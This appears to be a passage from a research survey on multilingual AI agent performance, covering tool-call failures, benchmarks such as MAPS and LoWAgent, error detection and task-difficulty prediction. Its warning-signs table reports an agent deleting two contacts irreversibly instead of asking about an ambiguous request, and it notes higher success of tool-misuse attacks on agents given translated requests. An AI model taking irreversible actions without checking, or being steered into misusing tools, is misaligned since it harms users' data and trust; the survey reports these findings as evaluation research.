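| All output tokens | 1.07–1.15, or 0.94 for Qwen 3.7 Max | 1.05–1.27 | 1.15–1.66 |

The agents took about as many turns in low-resource languages as in English but read almost twice as many tokens. Tokenization is probably the main reason. A company that pays by the token would pay considerably more for the same work in Burmese.

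On shopping tasks, the agents also made 1.3 to 1.8 times as many tool calls in low-resource languages as in English, and 54% to 69% of their product searches found nothing, compared with 6% to 17% in English. In one task, Qwen 3.8 Max needed 25 calls in English and 201 in Telugu to put the same four products in the cart. It began the Telugu task with English search phrases, and 126 of its 158 searches returned nothing.

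The shop's search tool is also partly responsible, because it ranks products by the words they share with the query. A query that uses a slightly different form of a word can therefore miss the product, and word endings change often in many of the tested languages. With a better search tool, many of these calls might succeed without any change to the model.

### A request in one language, tools in another

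Many people would use an agent in their own language while its tools and documents stay in English. Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MAPS* by translating only the requests, for 805 tasks in 11 languages. The agents originally ran on different models, some from 2023 and 2024, so the researchers repeated the tests with GPT-5 mini for every task. The table gives the average change from English in points.

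| Test | Original models | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research and everyday questions), accuracy | −12 | −10 |
| MATH (difficult mathematics problems), accuracy | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| SWE-Bench (repairing software), accuracy | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| Agent Security Benchmark, successful attacks | +14.6 | +14.6 |

Scores changed little in mathematics and programming but fell on tests that rely more on ordinary language. The same agent lost 12 points on GAIA and almost nothing on MATH, so the agent doesn't explain the difference. Formulas and program code probably let the agent work out what to do without understanding every word, as with Qwen3-4B on PolyMath's Swahili problems. However, MAPS has no language with as little training text as Yoruba or Khmer, so it doesn't show that mathematics scores would change as little in such languages.

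The higher number of successful attacks may be more serious, since these attacks try to make an agent misuse its tools. The paper is unclear about whether the attacks were translated, though. It says the adversarial prompts were left unchanged, but later attributes the result to direct translations of English attacks.

Hofman and colleagues also translated the requests back into English before giving them to the agent. Accuracy on GAIA rose from 35.8% to 42.0%, closing about half of the gap to the English score of 47.4%. They attribute the rest of the gap to deeper limits in how agents reason across languages. But the agent received only English requests in this experiment, so errors from translating each request twice are a likelier cause. Native speakers judged 5.8% of the first translations impossible to answer reliably. If the agent would have solved 47.4% of those tasks in English, these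 faulty translations alone would lower its accuracy by about 2.7 points.

Other researchers have studied single tool calls, where it is easier to see what went wrong. *Lost in Execution* (Luo and colleagues, 2026) has 200 tasks in four languages. According to Caciolai and colleagues, it divides the gap between languages into failures to understand the request and values that don't match what the tool expects. *An Actionable Diagnosis of Multilingual, Multi-Agent Planning Failures* (2026) points out that because *Lost in Execution* covers only single calls, it can't show whether an agent would notice an error message and correct itself.

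A tool call can fail because the agent enters a correct value in the wrong language. If a user asks in Spanish for flights to London, an agent may choose the correct tool but enter "Londres" where the tool accepts only "London". Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, find that this failure is common, that ordinary fine-tuning on examples reduces it substantially, and that more complex reinforcement learning adds little. A developer could also let the tool accept both names, which would help every agent that uses it.

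The language of the tool descriptions matters too. In *SEATauBench* (2026), the average success rate on a single attempt fell from 68% with English descriptions to 55% when some were in Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Chinese. Most of the drop came when the first language was added. A company whose users write in Thai may therefore be safer leaving its tool descriptions in English.

### Websites in other languages

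Agents that browse the web have to read whole pages in the user's language. *GTA* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a browsing agent solved 0% of its tasks on a German site and an Italian site and 2.9% on a Japanese one, compared with 6.0% and 8.2% on two American health sites. This is weak evidence for an effect of language, because the sites had different tasks and success varied widely even among English sites. The agent also ran on GPT-4o, an old model, and failed almost everything in English too.

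*LoWAgent* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, October 2026) makes a much better comparison. It uses six websites, including a shop, a railway booking system and a government portal. Each site has the same database and tasks in English, Bengali, Hindi, Urdu and Amharic. Native speakers reviewed the translations. The table gives the success rate in English and the change from it, in percentage points, for the other languages.

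| Model | English (%) | Bengali | Hindi | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4 | −3.7 | −1.5 | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3 | −7.3 | −6.6 | −9.3 | −16.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6 | −11.2 | −8.9 | −15.6 | −14.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64.2 | −14.4 | −10.4 | −15.1 | −33.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9 | −16.0 | −11.6 | −12.7 | −34.5 |

Gemini's results help rule out faulty translations as the main cause of the other models' losses. Gemini solved 84.9% of the Hindi tasks, so at most about 15% can be impossible. GPT-6 Luna solved 74.7%, so it must have failed at least a tenth of the Hindi tasks that Gemini solved. GPT-6 Luna also lost more than the older GPT-5.6 Luna in every language but Amharic, so a newer model isn't necessarily better outside English.

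In one failed Bengali task, an agent reached the right part of the shop and found the product, but skipped the price filter it had used in English and chose an item outside the price range. Like Claude on the simulated phone, the agent understood much of the request but left out a necessary step.

All of these tests except *GTA* give agents the same jobs in every language, but people in different places may need different jobs done. *WorldBench* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead collects 1,600 everyday tasks from eight cultures in seven languages, with help from people who know those cultures and languages. Agents were unreliable on these tasks, especially when the tasks were long or required them to change nothing beyond what was asked. Local tasks are more realistic, but their results are harder to compare between languages, as with INCLUDE's local exam questions.

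GAIA-v2-LILT, a 2026 version of GAIA in five languages besides English, translates the tasks and then adapts them to each place. The name refers to LILT, a company that sells language services and has a commercial interest in showing that plain translation isn't enough. LILT's results, including any on agents that work in a computer terminal, are best treated as tentative until researchers without that interest replicate them.

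## Can known failures flag tasks that are hard for agents?

Running an agent on a long task takes time and money, so it would help to know beforehand which tasks it is likely to fail. Known failures, such as answers that change with the wording or searches that return nothing outside English, might be signs that a particular answer is wrong, that a task is hard for most agents, or that an agent will succeed on some attempts at a task and fail on others.

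A task can be hard without making an agent unreliable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, run each task several times and calculate

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of attempts that succeed.

| Successful attempts | p | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
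| 0 of 5 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

An agent that fails a task every time gets a perfect score for consistency. Some of the agents tested were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they failed those tasks every time.

### Disagreement as a sign of a wrong answer

One way to look for wrong answers is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers differ. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) tried this with LLaDA, an open model from 2025 that can fill in the words of an answer in any order. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, LLaDA's answers disagreed more when it was wrong (0.59 on average) than when it was right (0.34).

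Disagreement only weakly predicts wrong answers. Its AUC was 0.66 on PopQA and 0.61 on two other sets of questions. The AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Detection works much better for "flickering" errors, which change from sample to sample, than for "ghost" errors, which stay much the same. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the AUC was 0.80 to 0.96 for flickering errors and 0.34 to 0.55 for ghost errors. The paper acknowledges that part of this difference is built in, because it sorts the errors by nearly the same statistic it uses to detect them. Even so, the method gives no warning when a model repeats the same mistake every time.

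Changing the prompt doesn't expose every stable mistake either. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) describes an exam question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. When the answer options were shuffled, Llama 3 8B switched between answers, but Llama 3 8B Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy. A check for disagreement would flag Llama 3 8B's answer but miss the Instruct model's.

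Ganesh and colleagues conclude that existing error detectors measure consistency rather than correctness. They tested four detectors on three datasets with 16 open models from 2024 or earlier. The detectors' average scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of detector and dataset, but between right and wrong answers in only 6. The scores therefore carry some information about correctness, except on TruthfulQA, where none of the four detectors separated right answers from wrong ones. This is probably because models tend to repeat the same popular misconceptions each time.

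Translation might reveal errors that repetition misses. Figures that Ohmer and colleagues published for GPT-3.5 in 2023 allow a rough comparison of the two. In the table, a changed answer counts as a warning that the original English answer was wrong. The table gives the percentages of wrong and right answers that would trigger the warning.

| Second request | PAWS-X, wrong flagged | PAWS-X, right flagged | XNLI, wrong flagged | XNLI, right flagged |
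|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same English question | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| German translation | 33 | 11 | 34 | 23 |
| Chinese translation | 29 | 22 | 43 | 29 |

The German check on PAWS-X is the most useful. Of every 100 English answers, about 77 were right and 23 were wrong. The check would flag roughly 8 of each, so about half of the flagged answers would be wrong, compared with 23% of all answers. It would still miss two thirds of the errors. On XNLI, it would flag nearly a quarter of the right answers.

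The comparison is unfair to repetition, because Ohmer and colleagues sampled at a low temperature, at which repeated answers hardly vary. A fair test would use a current model and take the same number of samples for both methods at a normal temperature.

Comparing free-text answers across languages is harder than comparing labels. *MultiLoKo* measures overlap only among correct answers, because for its questions it wasn't practical to decide whether two wrong answers in different languages match. Some differences between answers are also legitimate, such as when medical advice follows local guidelines.

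Getting a second opinion from an agent can mean running the whole task again, and an email it has already sent can't be recalled. Asking the agent how confident it is takes less computation. Rabanser and colleagues had agents rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. On simulated customer service, most models' ratings were no better than chance at identifying failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, the general test of research and everyday questions, most models' ratings were of some use. Recent models estimate their overall success rate more accurately than older ones, but that doesn't help a user decide which result to check.

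### Reworded tasks for agents

Rabanser and colleagues also tested how rewording affects agents. They ran 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, from Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in them.

GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and incomplete sentences. The prompt robustness of an agent is then

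prompt robustness = min(accuracy on reworded requests / accuracy on originals, 1).

If accuracy falls from 60% to 51%, prompt robustness is 51/60 = 0.85. If accuracy rises to 63%, the ratio is capped at 1. Chance alone therefore pushes the average below 1, because random losses lower it and the cap keeps random gains from offsetting them. When there are few tasks, a single task can also change the ratio noticeably. An agent that solves 13 of the 26 airline tasks in the original wording and 12 in the new one scores 0.92.

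The models differed widely in how well they handled reworded prompts, and the newest ones were generally somewhat better. Nearly all coped well with tool errors and changed data formats. When prompts were reworded, most leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a reworded airline request still leads to one of a few valid sequences of tool calls, while a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead the agent to run a different web search and then build on the mistake.

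The rewordings weren't always equivalent to the originals. One example question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but a published rewording names Paris, which saves the agent a step. GPT-4o had instructions to keep all the information, but the automatic filter removed only formatting debris and very short texts.

Rabanser and colleagues found no systematic relation between robustness and difficulty on GAIA, which has three levels of difficulty, from tasks with one or two steps to tasks with six or more. Agents that handled disturbances well on easy tasks tended to handle them well on hard ones too, so robustness looks more like a property of the agent than of the task. This suggests that sensitivity to rewording would not help to identify hard tasks.

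This evidence is firmer for tool errors and changed formats than for rewording. For most models, robustness to the first two stayed fairly stable across the difficulty levels, but prompt robustness, which the paper names as an exception, evidently varied more. Some of that variation may be noise, because accuracy is low on the hardest tasks. If accuracy falls from 10% to 8%, the ratio is 0.80, even though the difference is only 2 tasks in 100. Prompt robustness can help a company choose between agents, but there is no good evidence that it identifies hard tasks.

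*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) reports a clear drop in success on easier tasks. It has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and a program checks the final state of the database. Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original requests to 88.1% with the most heavily altered ones, and GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to 88.8%.

Prompt robustness would be 0.91 for Gemini, but the altered requests included irrelevant details and users correcting themselves partway through, as well as paraphrases. Each percentage also comes from 160 runs of the same 20 tasks, half of them with deliberate tool failures, so the drop of 14 successful runs could come from a few tasks. Gupta's result is better evidence that messy requests reduce success than that rewording alone does.

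### Wording or missing information?

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) studied wording and missing information separately. The researchers began with 718 requests that real users sent to coding agents. In 88% of them, the user stated only the problem, or the problem and a few incidental details. Only 7% of the tasks in two standard tests of software repair were that brief. The users' requests were also mostly casual, while the test tasks were mostly formal.

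The researchers took 381 tasks from the two tests, 192 bug fixes and 189 requests for new features. GPT-5.4 classified the sentences in each description by the kind of information they gave, then rewrote them in a casual style without changing code, error messages or file names. People checked samples of its work, and a second model checked every task. The table gives the average change in the share of tasks solved for four models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash, MiMo V2.5 Pro and the standard MiMo V2.5. Each model attempted each version of the tasks three times.

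| Change to the request | Bug fixes (points) | New features (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Casual style, same information | 0.0 | −1.8 |
| Reproduction steps, environment and other details removed | −1.8 | – |
| Desired behavior removed | −8.0 | – |
| Motivation removed | – | −3.4 |

Style had no significant effect for any of the four models, but leaving out the desired behavior lowered success by 7 to 9 points for all four. An agent that reads "The server crashes on empty input" learns what is wrong but not whether the server should return an error, ignore the input or ask for more. Leaving out the motivation did less harm, perhaps because a request for a new feature already contains the desired behavior. That loss was significant only for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

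All seven models in the main test did worse, by 6.4 points on average, when given a mixture of short, casual requests like those of real users. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 53.9% to 45.9%, a ratio of 0.85. Most of the loss probably came from information missing from the short requests rather than poor robustness to wording. The test didn't include the strongest coding models of 2026, which may be better at working out what a user wants.

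The user's behavior during a task can matter too. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) compared a neutral simulated user with a demanding expert who finds fault with details. With the expert, the share of tasks solved fell from 29.3% to 22.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 29.3% to 25.3% for GPT-5.5, but rose from 13.3% to 14.7% for Kimi K2.6. These percentages are consistent with 75 attempts per condition, which would make the largest drop five attempts and the rise one. The number of exchanges also nearly doubled with the expert for every model except Kimi, so the comparison doesn't test wording alone.

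### Estimating how hard a task is

The share of agents that solve a task is a poor measure of its difficulty when different agents attempt different tasks. If only strong agents attempt one task, only weak agents attempt another, and half of each group succeeds, both tasks have a 50% success rate even though the first is harder.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, corrects for this. Its simplest version gives each agent one number for ability, θ, and each task one number for difficulty, β. The probability that the agent solves the task is

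P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β))).

An agent with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of succeeding at a task with a difficulty of 0, 50% at a task with a difficulty of 1, and 27% at one with a difficulty of 2. A program adjusts all the abilities and difficulties together until these probabilities fit the recorded successes and failures as closely as possible. This is called the one-parameter model because each task has only one number, its difficulty.

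A task gets a high β if a faulty translation makes it impossible to complete or if its grader rejects correct work, so a high β doesn't necessarily mean that the task requires great skill. β also doesn't measure reliability directly. A predicted 50% chance of success could mean that an agent succeeds on half of its attempts at each such task, or that it always solves half of these tasks and never solves the rest.

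### Predicting difficulty before any agent runs

Estimating β this way requires many attempts by many agents. Two studies from 2026 tried to predict it from the task itself.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, used four tests of coding agents. Claude Opus 4.6 rated each task on features such as how specific the error description is, how much of the code an agent must understand, and how hard it is to check a solution. GPT-5.4 explored the code and added more ratings. Another model turned the task and its reference solution into a list of numbers. A linear formula then predicted β from the ratings and this list.

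The AUC in this study is the chance that a randomly chosen successful attempt has a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failed one. The baseline uses only each agent's average success rate, and the last column uses difficulties estimated from the real results.

| Coding test | Baseline | Predicted difficulty | Difficulty from real results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
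| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

These results are for new tasks from a test already used to fit the formula. When Ge and colleagues fitted it on three tests and applied it to a fourth, the model-written ratings reached 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, compared with baselines of 0.571 and 0.637. Ge and colleagues describe such predictions as a coarse first estimate.

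Some of the best information, such as the solution, is available to people designing a test but usually not to people asking an agent to fix a bug. On SWE-bench Verified, ratings based on the problem description alone reached 0.786, while ratings that also used the code, tests and solution reached 0.845.

Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, covered a much wider range of tasks. Their data include 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks and 497 combinations of a model with the software that lets it act as an agent. The tasks include office work, web browsing, mathematics and cybersecurity. They also explain why an AUC can make a poor prediction of difficulty look good.

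Suppose a strong agent solves 80 of 100 tasks and a weak one solves 20. A predictor that gives every task the same difficulty can still rank the attempts by the agents' ability. If we pick one success and one failure at random, the success comes from the strong agent 80% of the time, and the failure comes from the weak agent 80% of the time. The predictor therefore ranks the pair correctly in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and wrongly in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. In the other 32%, both attempts come from the same agent, and the tie counts as half. The AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, even though the predictor uses no information about the tasks.

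In the real data, guessing the same difficulty for every task scored 0.715 for the same reason. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the score to 0.806, even though this doesn't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark. Randomly shuffled difficulties scored only 0.610, because they interfere with the correct ranking of the agents. Ge and colleagues' baseline accounts for differences between agents, so the improvement over it is informative, but an AUC of 0.8 is not impressive by itself.

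Krsteski and Meyer therefore put the difficulties in each benchmark on a common scale and measured how well the predicted order of tasks matched the real one. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a reasoning trace for each task without carrying out the task. They then ran the trace through a small open model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and recorded how uncertain its prediction of each next token was. The table gives rank correlations.

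| Information used | Familiar benchmarks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Meaning of the reasoning trace, as a list of numbers | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Uncertainty of one small model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features, with five small models | 0.399 | 0.225 |

A correlation of 0.399 is high enough to help sort a long list of candidate tasks, but too low to decide whether a particular task is safe to give to an agent. In a related comparison with somewhat higher correlations, a similar predictor picked the harder of two tasks from the same benchmark 68% of the time on familiar benchmarks and 60% on unseen ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

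They also suggest looking for faulty tasks by subtracting predicted from observed difficulty. One software task with missing instructions was 1.41 units harder than predicted, and one that models had probably seen in training was 0.56 units easier. But the predicted difficulty was 0.05 for both, so the prediction added no information about how the two tasks differ beyond their success rates of 9% and 72%.

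Neither study tested whether sensitivity to rewording or translation improves the predictions. Such sensitivity could also be mostly a sign of general difficulty. For example, Kang and colleagues' detector of misunderstandings often flagged hard mathematics problems for translation when they were already in English.

### Warning signs worth testing

The evidence supports a short list of features to look for in a task before giving it to an agent. Most of this evidence shows that the features can cause failures, not that they predict which new tasks will fail.

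| Warning sign | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The request doesn't state the desired result | Success on bug fixes fell by 8.0 points in the tests by Kim and colleagues | Strong for software repair, unknown elsewhere |
| The request has two readings, and one leads to an action that can't be undone | Claude Opus 4.7 deleted two contacts instead of asking, in all nine attempts in three languages | Weak, from a single task |
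| The user writes a name in one script and the database stores it in another | A loss of about 2 points on phone tasks in Hindi, Japanese and Mandarin | Moderate, for a small effect |
| The agent must search a catalogue that matches exact words | In low-resource languages, 54% to 69% of product searches found nothing, against 6% to 17% in English | Strong for wasted searches, weaker for failed tasks |
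| A program accepts the reply only in a strict format | Valid JSON from Llama 3 8B fell from 94.7% to 14.8% with one paraphrase | Strong for some small models, weak for current agents |

Search can also make an agent unreliable within one language. Ganesh and colleagues let older models look up Wikipedia passages with a search tool that matched words rather than meanings. Paraphrases of the same question often retrieved different passages, most often for questions on which the models' answers were unstable.

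Casual spelling and grammar don't belong on the list, since they had no consistent effect on the coding agents. Disagreement between answers doesn't belong on it either, because it can be seen only after the agent has run, though it can be a reason to check a finished answer.

To test the list, researchers could have two people mark the warning signs in a new set of tasks before any agent attempts them. Several agents would then try each task at least five times, to separate the tasks they always fail from those they sometimes solve. The list would be useful if it predicted the order of difficulty within a benchmark better than description length does. For tasks in other languages, it should also predict difficulty better than the English results do, because in OmnilingualGAIA2 the types of task kept much the same order of difficulty across languages.

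A second experiment could show whether the signs cause the failures. Researchers would make a version of each marked task without the sign, for example by stating the desired result, storing names in both scripts, or letting the search tool recognize different word endings, and run both versions equally often. Kim and colleagues could detect an effect of 8 points with 192 tasks and three runs of each version. Detecting an effect of 2 points with the same confidence would take about 16 times as many tasks, or roughly 3,000, because the number needed quadruples each time the effect halves. A test of a few hundred tasks could therefore measure the effect of a missing goal, but probably not the effect of names in another script.
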